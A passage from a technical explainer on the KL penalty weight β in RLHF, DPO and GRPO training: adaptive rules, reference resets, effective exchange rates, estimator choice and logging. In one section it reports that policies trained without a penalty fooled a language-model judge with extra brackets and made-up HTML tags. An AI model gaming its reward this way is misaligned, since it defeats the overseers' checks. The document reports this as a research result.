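Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It has a β as well, which plays the same part as in RLHF. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, works as follows:

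1. Take two alternatives to the current β, a lower one, β/(1 + ε), and a higher one, β/(1 − ε), where ε is small.
2. Estimate how a policy trained at each alternative would behave. For the lower β, the code pushes the policy's raw outputs slightly further from the reference model's. For the higher β, it pulls them slightly closer.
3. Compare how strongly each version favours the preferred response over the rejected one.
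4. If that preference strengthens steadily as β falls, use the lower β for this pair. If it strengthens steadily as β rises, use the higher one. Otherwise keep the current β.
5. After the update, set the new baseline β to the average of the values used in the batch.

If ε is 0.01, β is 0.1, and 60% of pairs get the lower value, 20% the higher one and 20% the current one, the next baseline β is about 0.0996. If those proportions stayed the same, β would halve in about 176 updates. The method adds little computation because DPO already computes the outputs of both models.

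The earlier β-DPO adjusts β once per batch and raises it when the model separates the two responses by a wide margin. ε-DPO tends to do the reverse, giving a higher β to pairs that the model finds confusing. In a standard chat evaluation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate after correcting for response length was 40.3% for ordinary DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. Lee and colleagues took the β-DPO figure from its original report, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. Still, if opposite rules can both help, the improvement may depend less on the particular signal than the arguments for each method imply.

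These rules also differ greatly in how fast they can move the weight:

| Signal | The weight rises when | Fastest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Measured KL, 2019 rule | KL is above target | 35 batches |
| Measured KL, PID | KL is above target or rising | 1 batch |
| Batch accuracy | more answers are correct | never (the whole range is a factor of 1.76) |
| Sign of the average reward | the average is positive | 70 batches |
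| Percentile of the log-ratio | the policy is closer to the reference | 1 batch |
| Comparison of nearby values of β | a higher β would separate more pairs | 69 batches if ε is 0.01 |

A rising β therefore indicates excess divergence only under the first two rules. Under the others, it may mean that the model is getting more answers right, or even moving back towards the reference.

### Moving the reference instead of β

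A training run can also loosen the KL penalty on a preset schedule that doesn't depend on any measurement. It can lower β over time, or it can keep β fixed and replace the reference policy with the current policy every fixed number of steps, which is called a reference reset.

In theory, the two should have similar effects. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). The second starts from that result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again, which gives

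ρ·exp(2r/β)

up to rescaling. After i rounds, the policy is the one that a single round with weight β/i would produce. In the Gaussian case from the previous section, with σ = 1 and β = 0.5, each round ends 2 nats from its own reference. After five rounds the policy is 50 nats from the original model, although the KL measured from the current reference has never exceeded 2.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary:

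| Model | GRPO, fixed penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Ackermann and colleagues compared gold scores at different distances from the initial model for the smaller Pythia model, and decreasing β did not match the resets. This suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty, since otherwise a lower or scheduled β should have done as well.

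Their explanation concerns the path training takes. After each reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradients are large. Once the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a region where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. In the same period, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs, as judged by the gold model, so the next round began with a more reliable reward. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't capture these changes because it describes only the end point of each round.

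The advantage of resets may not extend to other tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three sizes of Qwen model, while an ordinary KL penalty scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Resets also need many more gradient steps. Ackermann and colleagues got better results on AlpacaFarm when they replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on large gradients, scoring 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

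Resets look even weaker in preference optimization. TR-DPO updates the reference model during DPO training, and in the summarization experiments its results were within about two percentage points of ordinary DPO's on all four models. Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO moved further from the initial model than ε-DPO and performed worse at the same divergence.

### Where practice stands

Lambert describes current practice as a return to a small constant β, or to no KL term in many recipes for reasoning models. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used RLHF library, had an adaptive controller as late as version 0.11.4, but a later rewrite removed it. Open-instruct, the code behind one of the OLMo training runs, uses a constant β of 0.05. The libraries verl and TorchRL still offer a target-KL controller.

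Some prominent recipes have no KL penalty against a reference policy. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also co-authored TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets β to zero.

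One reason for the change is that long tasks with tools have made a different kind of drift more urgent. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the system that generates its responses often uses slightly older weights than the system that trains it. The two can then assign different probabilities to the same token, which makes the updates unreliable. In the TMax runs, instability was absent below five turns and grew once tasks went past ten. A penalty tied to the starting model does little to correct this mismatch. Newer methods instead ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training policies.

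Another reason is that checkers are harder to exploit than learned reward models. Reinforcement learning also seems to keep the model fairly close to its starting point without a penalty, because it trains on the model's own outputs. Lambert cites a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal which found that, among policies that solve a new task, this kind of training favours those with a lower KL from the original model. The study also found that KL drift predicts how much a model forgets its earlier skills, so the divergence is worth recording even when β is zero. Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, but the KL can then no longer be measured during training.

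How safe it is to drop the penalty depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, once with a rule-based check of the answer and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. The judge could see the correct answer. Accuracy on held-out problems was:

| Reward and model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
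|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model did far worse after training without a penalty than it had before training. In the runs with the smaller model, policies trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

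These results support using a KL penalty when the reward is easy to exploit, but they don't support changing its weight during the run. The case for an adaptive weight is strongest when researchers need to compare runs at equal divergence, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, or when they cannot know the scale of the reward in advance, as with Feng and colleagues. For a single run with a familiar reward, it is simpler to try a few constant values of β, and changes in the logged total reward then cannot come from changes in β.

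## Why is the coefficient in the code not the true exchange rate?

The amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence can change even when β is constant, because training code may also rescale the scores, average the penalty over tokens, or use an approximation whose gradient differs from that of the KL divergence. Some of these change the amount gradually over a run, much as a controller would.

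### The effective exchange rate

Write r for the raw score, as it comes out of the reward model or checker, and measure the KL divergence over whole responses. Suppose that, after all the processing, training maximizes

a·E[r] − b·KL(π, ρ)

The effective exchange rate is b/a, the weight on the divergence divided by the weight on the raw score. It is the amount of raw reward that offsets one nat of divergence in the objective. In the simplest code, a is 1 and b is β, so the rate is β. Multiplying a and b by the same number changes the size of the updates but not the policy that maximizes the objective.

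Some operations produce different weights for different prompts, or even for different tokens. A run then has many exchange rates at once, and any single figure is an average of them.

### Reward gain

The 2019 code multiplies each raw score by a gain g and adds a bias. The raw score therefore has a weight of g, so the true exchange rate is β/g. According to Hugging Face, g is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the raw scores on the reference policy's responses. If the standard deviation is 2, g is 0.5, and a β of 0.1 gives a rate of 0.2.

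Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model so that when one response scores one raw unit higher than another, the predicted odds that a labeller will prefer it are 2.72 to 1. At a rate of 0.2 raw units per nat, each extra nat must multiply those odds by about 1.22 to offset the penalty.

In the runs that collected new labels, each of the 19 retrainings started from a new random output layer, so keeping the scores normalized would require a new gain each time. A reward model trained on more labels may predict choices more confidently, which would spread out its raw scores. If their standard deviation rose from 2 to 3, a fixed β of 0.1 would mean a rate of 0.3 raw score units per nat instead of 0.2, though the penalty would still be 0.1 standard deviations per nat.

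A target-KL controller compensates for a change in the gain g the same way it compensates for doubled rewards. If g halves, the logged β also halves, but the exchange rate returns to its original value.

The bias doesn't affect the exchange rate and matters only when the code also sets some scores directly. In the style tasks, a response with no period between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed score of −1, one standard deviation below the reference policy's average. Moving from that score to the average offset 6.7 nats of KL at a β of 0.15, and would have offset 33 nats if a controller had lowered β to 0.03.

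### Running scales and clipping

Some code divides each score by s, a running standard deviation of recent scores. The gain is then 1/s and the exchange rate is β·s. If β stays at 0.1 while s falls from 1 to 0.4 because the policy settles on a few kinds of high-scoring response, the exchange rate falls from 0.1 to 0.04.

Clipping limits scores to a fixed range, within which the exchange rate is still β. But when a response already scores at the upper limit, a higher raw score doesn't increase its reward, so it can't offset the penalty for another nat of KL divergence.

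In the earlier Gaussian example, with a standard deviation of 1 and a target of 6 nats, the optimal policy without clipping has an average score of 3.46, and about two-thirds of its responses score above 3. If we clip the scores at 3, a policy that produces only responses at the limit has a divergence of 6.6 nats, because the reference policy produces such responses about once in 740 attempts and log 740 is 6.6. Diverging further would not increase the reward, so a controller with a target of 10 nats would keep lowering β towards zero without reaching the target.

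### Whitening the total reward

In the verl library, PPO-style code first subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward at each token. It then estimates advantages, which measure how much better each token did than expected, and whitens them by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

Whitening does not change the exchange rate between the score and the log-ratio. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and β is 0.1, whitening raises the weight on the score from 1 to 2 and the weight on the log-ratio from 0.1 to 0.2, so the rate is still 0.1. Whitening does change the strength of both relative to any separate term in the loss, such as an entropy bonus.

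Dividing by s before subtracting the penalty therefore gives a rate of β·s, while dividing afterwards gives β. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) makes the same distinction between PPO, which normalizes the reward and penalty together, and GRPO, which normalizes only the reward and adds the penalty to the loss separately.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

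With G responses in each prompt's group, the version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) computes each response's advantage as

A = (r − group mean) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The loss also contains β times an estimate of the KL divergence, which the code does not divide by σ. The weight on the raw score is therefore 1/σ and the weight on the divergence is β, so the rate is β·σ.

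This also cancels any earlier gain. If the code doubles every score, σ doubles too, and the advantages are the same as before.

When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a large group with success rate p has

σ = √(p(1 − p))

The rate is 0.5β at 50% success and 0.22β at either 5% or 95%. If every response in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and only the penalty affects the update.

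Groups with identical scores are common on easy and hard prompts, and they raise the average rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a group's reward update is proportional to its standard deviation. For a prompt with success rate p, the average weight on the raw score is E[σ]/(p(1 − p)), where E[σ] is the average standard deviation over many groups, including those where it is zero. The penalty has weight β in every group, so the average rate is

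β·p(1 − p)/E[σ]

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate | Rate in a large group | Groups of eight with identical scores | Average rate over groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50β | 1% | 0.54β |
| 80% | 0.40β | 17% | 0.47β |
| 95% | 0.22β | 66% | 0.40β |
| 99% | 0.10β | 92% | 0.38β |

At 95% success, two groups in three contribute a penalty and no reward signal, which nearly doubles the average rate. As the success rate approaches 100%, the average rate approaches β/√(G − 1), or 0.38β for groups of eight. (verl uses the sample standard deviation, which is 7% larger for groups of this size, so its rates are 7% higher.)

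If β is constant and success rises from 50% to 95% during a run, the exchange rate falls by about a quarter with groups of eight and by more than half with very large groups. This fall could undo the effect of some adaptive rules. For example, the EXPO rule of Lin and colleagues raises β with accuracy, from 0.0146 at 50% to 0.0174 at 95%. If the code also divides by σ and keeps the penalty in the loss, the exchange rate in a large group still falls, from 0.0073 to 0.0038.

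Most criticism of this division concerns the reward side of the same effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group split 7–1, whose smaller standard deviation inflates its advantages relative to those of an evenly split group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias because some questions get more weight than others. In large groups, the division amounts to maximizing 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. Raising success from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to that quantity, and raising it from 89% to 99% adds 0.48. At a β of 0.04, the first improvement offsets the penalty on 5 nats of divergence, and the second offsets the penalty on 12. Without the division, each would offset the penalty on 2.5 nats.

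### Leaving out the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ. Its recipe also drops the KL term, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, so its exchange rate is zero. Other recipes, such as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), combine the simpler advantage with a KL penalty in the loss.

The rate in that case is β·G/(G − 1), whatever the success rate. For groups of eight, this is 1.14β. It is slightly above β because the mean that the code subtracts includes each response's own score, which shrinks the advantages by one-eighth in groups of that size. A related method, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others. Its implementation in verl multiplies the advantages by G/(G − 1), which makes the rate exactly β.

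*DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Its final training stage mixes reasoning, agent and general tasks. A run like this may have no single β, even before any rescaling.

### GRPO with the penalty in the reward

Subtracting the penalty from the reward before group normalization makes the exchange rate β within any one group, because both terms are then divided by the same number. But if all the responses in a group have the same score, their total rewards differ only through the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation of those totals cancels β.

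Suppose β is 0.01 and the log-ratios of a group's responses have a standard deviation of 2 nats. If the scores are identical, the total rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02, and dividing by it raises the weight on the log-ratio from 0.01 to 0.5. In a group whose scores split 7–1, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the weight is 0.03. The penalty is therefore about 16 times stronger in the group whose scores don't distinguish between responses. Halving β would not weaken the penalty there, because the standard deviation would also halve. On easy prompts, where most groups have identical scores, the average exchange rate can be far above β.

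### Tokens, responses and length

β also depends on whether the code measures divergence per response or per token. Suppose a policy diverges by 0.02 nats at each token, and β is 0.1. For a 200-token response the total is 4 nats, and for a 2,000-token response it is 40 nats. If the code sums the log-ratios, the penalties are 0.4 and 4. If it averages them, the penalty is 0.002 for both.

For a response of T tokens, averaging therefore gives a rate of β/T per nat of whole-response divergence, which is 0.0005 for the short response and 0.00005 for the long one. If responses grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens during training, the rate falls by a factor of four with no change in β. Averaging also means that padding a response with text close to the reference policy's can dilute the penalty.

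In the loss, the code has to combine the terms for individual tokens into one number, and verl offers four ways to do this. Take a batch of two responses, with 100 and 900 tokens, in an array 1,000 tokens wide. Each token then gets the following weight:

| Setting in verl | Token in the 100-token response | Token in the 900-token response |
|---|---|---|
| token-mean | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| seq-mean-token-sum | 1/2 | 1/2 |
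| seq-mean-token-mean | 1/200 | 1/1,800 |
| seq-mean-token-sum-norm | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

The exchange rate within a response is the same under all four settings, as long as the reward and KL terms use the same one. It can change when they use different settings. For example, if the code sums the reward term over tokens but takes the token mean of the KL term, the weights in this batch are 1/2 and β/1,000. The rate is then β/500, where 500 is the average response length.

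The third setting matches the original GRPO formula, which divides each response's terms by its length. If a wrong answer is nine times as long as another, each of its tokens is discouraged one-ninth as strongly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a length bias and reports it in many open-source PPO implementations too. It recommends dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. The fourth setting in verl is meant to do this, but it divides by the width of the array, which, according to a comment in the code, should ideally stay constant during training.

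When the penalty is part of the reward, discounting can make the exchange rate depend on response length in another way. Ziegler and colleagues did not use discounting, so their runs avoided this. With a discount of 0.999 per token and a 1,000-token response, the score arrives at the last token and counts for 37% of its value at the first. The first token's own penalty counts in full, so the exchange rate for that token is about 2.7β.

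### Three estimators of one divergence

The KL estimate in the log need not match the penalty that the optimizer applies. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that most libraries now offer. For a token sampled from the policy, with π and ρ its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy:

- k1 = log(π/ρ)
- k2 = ½·(log(π/ρ))²
- k3 = ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ)

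k1 is the familiar log-ratio, noisy and often negative. k2 is never negative and is less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds ρ/π − 1 to k1. That extra term averages zero over the policy's own samples, so k3 is correct on average, and it is never negative either.

Schulman tested them on two pairs of normal distributions. The table gives errors and standard deviations relative to the true divergence:

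| True KL (nats) | Estimator | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | k1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.005 | k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 |
| 0.005 | k3 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | k1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | k2 | 25% | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | k3 | 0 | 1.70 |

For logging a small divergence, k3 is clearly better than k1, but these results apply only to tokens sampled from the policy being measured. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of k3 over tokens from any other source does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. That includes tokens from an older version of the policy.

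Some code also alters the estimates. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that AlpacaFarm replaces negative values of k1 with zero, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In the three-token example from the first section, where the true divergence is 0.275 nats, this would raise the average to 0.458 nats. A controller using that average would raise β even though the policy had not changed.

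### The gradient can differ from the logged value

When the KL penalty is in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number attached to each sampled token, but when it is in the loss, the code differentiates the estimator itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names where the penalty goes as a key difference between PPO, which puts a per-token penalty in the reward, and GRPO, which adds an estimator of the divergence (k3) directly to the loss.

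Liu and colleagues compare a KL penalty in the reward with one used as a loss by finding the number that multiplies the gradient of log π for each sampled token. A positive number lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it. For the true KL gradient, the number is the log-ratio, k1. Putting k1 in the reward gives the same number. Using k2 as a loss does too, because k2 is half the squared log-ratio, and its gradient is the log-ratio times the gradient of log π.

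When k1 is used as a loss, its derivative with respect to the log-probability of each sampled token is 1. The gradient therefore doesn't depend on the reference policy, and it averages to zero because a policy cannot raise or lower all its probabilities at once. The log can show an accurate KL divergence and a β of 0.5 while the effective exchange rate is zero.

Liu and colleagues tested this case by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,300 mathematics problems. With k1 as a loss and β at 0.5, the training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that, at several values of β, using k1 as a loss made training unstable for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perhaps because it adds noise to every update.

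With k3 as a loss, the number is 1 − ρ/π. This is close to the log-ratio only when the two policies nearly agree:

| π/ρ | True KL gradient | k3 as a loss | k3 relative to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1.00 | 1.44 |
| 1/10 | −2.30 | −9.00 | 3.9 |
| 1/100 | −4.61 | −99.00 | 21 |

Multiplying β by the last column gives an exchange rate for each token. The penalty pulls a token back with about a fifth of the intended force if the policy has made it 100 times as likely, and with 21 times the intended force if the policy has made it 100 times less likely, although the policy will rarely sample a token of the second kind. On average, this gradient reduces the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy at each token, rather than from the policy to the reference policy. That divergence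 mainly penalizes a policy for dropping tokens that the reference policy would use.

This weakens the penalty on tokens that the policy has made much more common, where the penalty is most likely to be needed to prevent reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 as losses at the same β, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference.

The code in verl caps k3 at 10, a value it reaches when the policy makes a token about 14 times less likely than the reference policy does. Above the cap the gradient is zero, so k3 no longer pulls the token's probability back toward the reference, whereas without the cap it would pull too hard.

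### Later tokens, and k3 in the reward

Even using k2 as a loss does not give the full KL gradient if the code computes it token by token, as most code does. Each token's contribution to the gradient then depends only on its own log-ratio, even though an early token can lead the policy into text that the reference policy would hardly ever write. When k1 is in the reward and there is no discounting, the early token is also penalized for the divergence that follows it. Liu and colleagues avoid this complication by treating the whole response as a single action.

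Shah and colleagues use the whole-response divergence as their standard, and by that standard only k1 in the reward gives the right gradient among the four combinations they tested:

| Estimator and placement | Correct gradient on average | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | yes | stable |
| k1 as a loss | no | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | no | partial or complete collapse |
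| k3 as a loss | no | stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward happens because k3 penalizes tokens that the policy already uses too little. If the policy has made a token ten times less likely than it is under the reference policy, k1 is −2.3. The code subtracts this from the reward, so the token gets a bonus that helps restore its probability. k3 is +6.7, so subtracting it lowers the reward and pushes the policy further from the reference. Both estimators have the same average, so a log of the mean KL does not show the difference.

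At a β of 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward outperformed k3 as a loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. They conclude that correct gradients should be the default. However, the same β does not give the two methods the same exchange rate, and both methods performed better with a lower β. Some of the gap could therefore come from a difference in penalty strength rather than from the gradients. Comparing the methods at equal divergence would separate the two explanations.

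### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

Large runs usually generate a batch of responses and then make several updates with it, so the current policy, π, moves slightly away from π_old, the policy that generated the tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by π/π_old and uses the product as the loss, which corrects the average for the mismatch between the two policies.

It also repairs the gradient. The factor π/π_old depends on the policy, so it contributes a derivative of its own. By the product rule, the number that multiplies the gradient of log π becomes

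(π/π_old)·(k3 + 1 − ρ/π) = (π/π_old)·log(π/ρ)

For the token that the policy has made ten times less likely, k3 is 6.70 and 1 − ρ/π is −9, so their sum is the log-ratio, −2.30. The correction still works when the two policies are identical and the factor equals 1, provided the code differentiates through the factor instead of treating it as a constant. DeepSeek says it made the change because the uncorrected k3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that the policy has made very unlikely, which made training unstable. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the same correction for GRPO.

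The corrected penalty has a rate of β for each token's own divergence, but it still omits the effect on later tokens. Shah and colleagues note that including this effect would require a ratio for the whole response. That ratio is very noisy for long responses because it is the product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios.

### Operations and their effect on the rate

The rate in this table is in raw reward per nat of whole-response divergence, and each row applies when the rest of the code is in its simplest form.

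| Operation | Effective exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply scores by a gain g | β/g |
| Add a constant to every score | β |
| Divide scores by a running standard deviation s | β·s |
| Clip scores | β inside the range; no finite rate beyond it |
| Whiten the total reward or its advantages | β |
| Divide advantages by the group's σ, penalty in the loss | β·σ; only the penalty acts if σ is 0 |
| The same, with right-or-wrong scores and large groups | β·√(p(1 − p)) |
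| Divide by the group's σ, penalty in the reward | β within a group; β cancels if all scores agree |
| Subtract the group mean only, penalty in the loss | β·G/(G − 1) |
| Average the penalty over T tokens, but not the reward term | β/T |
| Average both terms over tokens in the same way | β within each response |
| k1 in the reward | β |
| k1 as a loss | 0 |
| k2 as a loss, token by token | β, without the effect on later tokens |
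| k3 as a loss | β·(1 − ρ/π)/log(π/ρ) for each token, without the effect on later tokens |
| k3 times π/π_old as a loss | β, without the effect on later tokens |

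## What must be logged, and how is the exchange rate rebuilt from a full log?

The effective exchange rate depends on β and on everything the code does to the score and the penalty. If the log records all of this, the rate can be rebuilt by finding the β that applied to each batch and converting it to raw reward per nat of divergence. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from misreading a field, such as mistaking per-token KL for per-response KL.

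### The minimum record

The first seven items in this table can change at every update, so the log must include their values for each batch. The rest must be saved at the start of the run, and again whenever they change or the run restarts.

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| β as applied to this batch | Gives the nominal weight on the divergence |
| Unsmoothed KL, with its estimator, units and sampling temperature | Drives the controller, so replay depends on it |
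| Score, before and after rescaling | Allows a check on β and on the reward scale |
| Total reward, before whitening | Gives the penalty when subtracted from the score |
| Reward gain, clipping limits and share of scores at a limit | Converts β to raw reward, and shows where no finite rate exists |
| Standard deviation of each group or batch | Converts β if the code divides by it |
| Response lengths | Convert between token averages and response totals |
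| Placement of the penalty, in the reward or the loss | Determines which conversion applies |
| Reference checkpoint | Fixes the point from which the code measures KL |
| Batch size and number of parallel processes | Set the controller's speed, K |
| Controller state: β, target, horizon, clip and any running sums | Gives replay a starting point after each restart |
| Code version | Fixes constants that are not in the settings |

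A log should record both the KL estimator and where the penalty is applied, because Liu and colleagues showed that the same formula acts differently as a reward term and as a loss. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, TRL's current PPO trainer puts the penalty in the reward and offers a choice of k1 or k3. Shah and colleagues found that using k3 in the reward made training collapse, but a reader can't tell which estimator was used from a log that gives only a β of 0.05.

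The sampling temperature changes the KL. Hugging Face notes that the 2019 code divides the model's raw outputs by the temperature before computing log-probabilities. In an informal test without that step, the KL rose faster than expected. Recomputing the KL from saved checkpoints therefore requires the same temperature that the training run used. The temperature defaults to 0.7 in TRL's current PPO trainer and is 1.0 in the sample settings in verl's *Config Explanation*.

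### An invented log

The following log is invented. The run has a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.11. Batches of 1,000 responses and a horizon of 10,000 give a K of 0.1. The code multiplies each raw score by a reward gain of 0.5, then subtracts β times the response's total log-ratio. The score column holds the multiplied scores. The policy moves much faster than a real one would, to keep the table short.

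| Update | KL (nats) | Score | Total reward | Logged β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.1100 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.1078 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.1056 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 0.1035 |
| 5 | 5.40 | 2.86 | 2.31 | 0.1015 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 3.10 | 2.50 | 0.1004 |
| 7 | 7.50 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 0.1004 |
| 8 | 7.00 | 3.35 | 2.58 | 0.1100 |

With a full log, you can read β directly, compute it from the rewards, or reproduce it by replaying the controller's update rule. Comparing the three values exposes most errors.

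### Reading β directly

The last column is enough if each value is the β that the code used for that batch. But the code may record β after the controller changes it, in which case each value belongs to the next row.

Hugging Face's *ppo trainer*, the source file of TRL's old trainer, records β and then calls the controller, so its logged values are the ones it applied. For other code, the first row is a good test of whether β was recorded before or after the controller changed it. The policy starts identical to the reference, so the KL is zero and the controller lowers β by its maximum amount. If the first logged value equals the starting setting, as 0.1100 does here, the code recorded β before the change; otherwise the column would start at 0.1078.

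With the 2019 rule, a shift of one row causes an error of at most 2% when K is 0.1. A PID controller can make β many times larger in a single batch, so the same shift can cause a much larger error.

### The accounting identity

When the penalty is in the reward, the average total reward in a batch is the average score minus β times the average log-ratio. Rearranging gives

β = (score − total reward) / KL

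At update 6, this is (3.10 − 2.50)/6.0 = 0.10. The identity is exact for each batch if the logged KL and the penalty are computed from the same responses with the same estimator. It holds even when sampling noise makes the measured KL negative, because the penalty is then negative too.

The identity's estimate of β becomes unreliable as the KL approaches zero. The log rounds scores and total rewards to two decimal places, so their difference can be wrong by up to 0.01 and the resulting β by up to 0.01/KL. This error bound is 0.0017 at 6 nats and 0.2 at 0.05 nats. At update 2 the identity gives 0.20, almost twice the true value, and at update 1 it requires dividing by zero. Logging more decimal places reduces the error, but β can't be recovered when the KL is exactly zero, because it then has no effect on the total reward.

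Both rewards also have to be on the same scale. The raw score at update 6 is 6.20, and using it with a total of 2.50 would give a wrong β of 0.62. Logging the total after whitening causes a similar error, because the total is then in units of the batch's standard deviation.

Penalties unrelated to KL are another common source of error. Ai2's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, which documents the open-instruct code, describes a penalty of 10 on responses that do not end with a stop token. Suppose 5% of responses incur it, and a log includes it in the total reward but not in the score. The average gap between the two grows by 0.5, so at update 6 the identity would give 0.18 instead of 0.10.

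If the penalty is in the loss, the score and the total reward are equal, so the identity gives zero whatever β is. Instead, β can be recovered by dividing the KL term's contribution to the loss by the average value of the estimator.

### Replaying the rule

Replay starts from the initial β and applies the controller's rule to each logged KL in turn. The invented run uses the 2019 rule, which clips the relative error at 20% and multiplies it by K to get the proportional change in β.

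At updates 1 to 4, the KL is more than 20% below target, so the next β is 2% lower each time. At update 5, the KL is 10% below target, so the next β is 1% lower. At update 6, the KL is on target and β stays the same. At update 7, the KL is 25% above target, the clip reduces the error to 20%, and the next β is 2% higher.

| Update | Logged β | From the identity | From replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1100 | undefined | 0.1100 |
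| 2 | 0.1078 | 0.200 | 0.1078 |
| 3 | 0.1056 | 0.111 | 0.1056 |
| 4 | 0.1035 | 0.103 | 0.1035 |
| 5 | 0.1015 | 0.102 | 0.1015 |
| 6 | 0.1004 | 0.100 | 0.1004 |
| 7 | 0.1004 | 0.100 | 0.1004 |
| 8 | 0.1100 | 0.110 | 0.1025 |

At update 8, replay gives 0.1025, but the log and the identity both give 0.110. Rounding could explain a difference of at most 0.0014 at this KL. Since 0.1100 is also the starting value, the most likely explanation is that the run restarted after update 7 and the code created a new controller from the original settings.

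A replay that missed this restart would give a β about 7% too low for the rest of the run. The rule multiplies β by a factor that depends only on the KL, so an error in the starting value stays the same percentage. An error in K is worse because it compounds.

### Getting K right

In old TRL, the trainer passes the controller a step count equal to the batch size times the number of parallel processes. With a batch size of 256 on each of eight GPUs and a horizon of 10,000, K is 0.205. Replaying the log with a step count of 256 would give a K of 0.026. After 50 saturated updates above target, the actual β would have risen by a factor of 7.4, but the replayed β would have risen by a factor of only 1.29.

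When a method samples several responses per prompt, another possible mistake is to count prompts where the code counts responses, or the reverse. With 1,024 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and the same horizon, K is 0.10 if the code counts prompts and 0.82 if it counts responses. A saturated update changes β by 2% or 16%, respectively.

In RL4LMs, K is not a setting. The paper that introduced the library gives a value of 0.2, but the code multiplies the clipped error by 0.1. The file ends with a short test that shows the difference. It starts with a β of 0.1 and a target of 0.1, then feeds in KL values of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all far enough from the target to saturate the controller:

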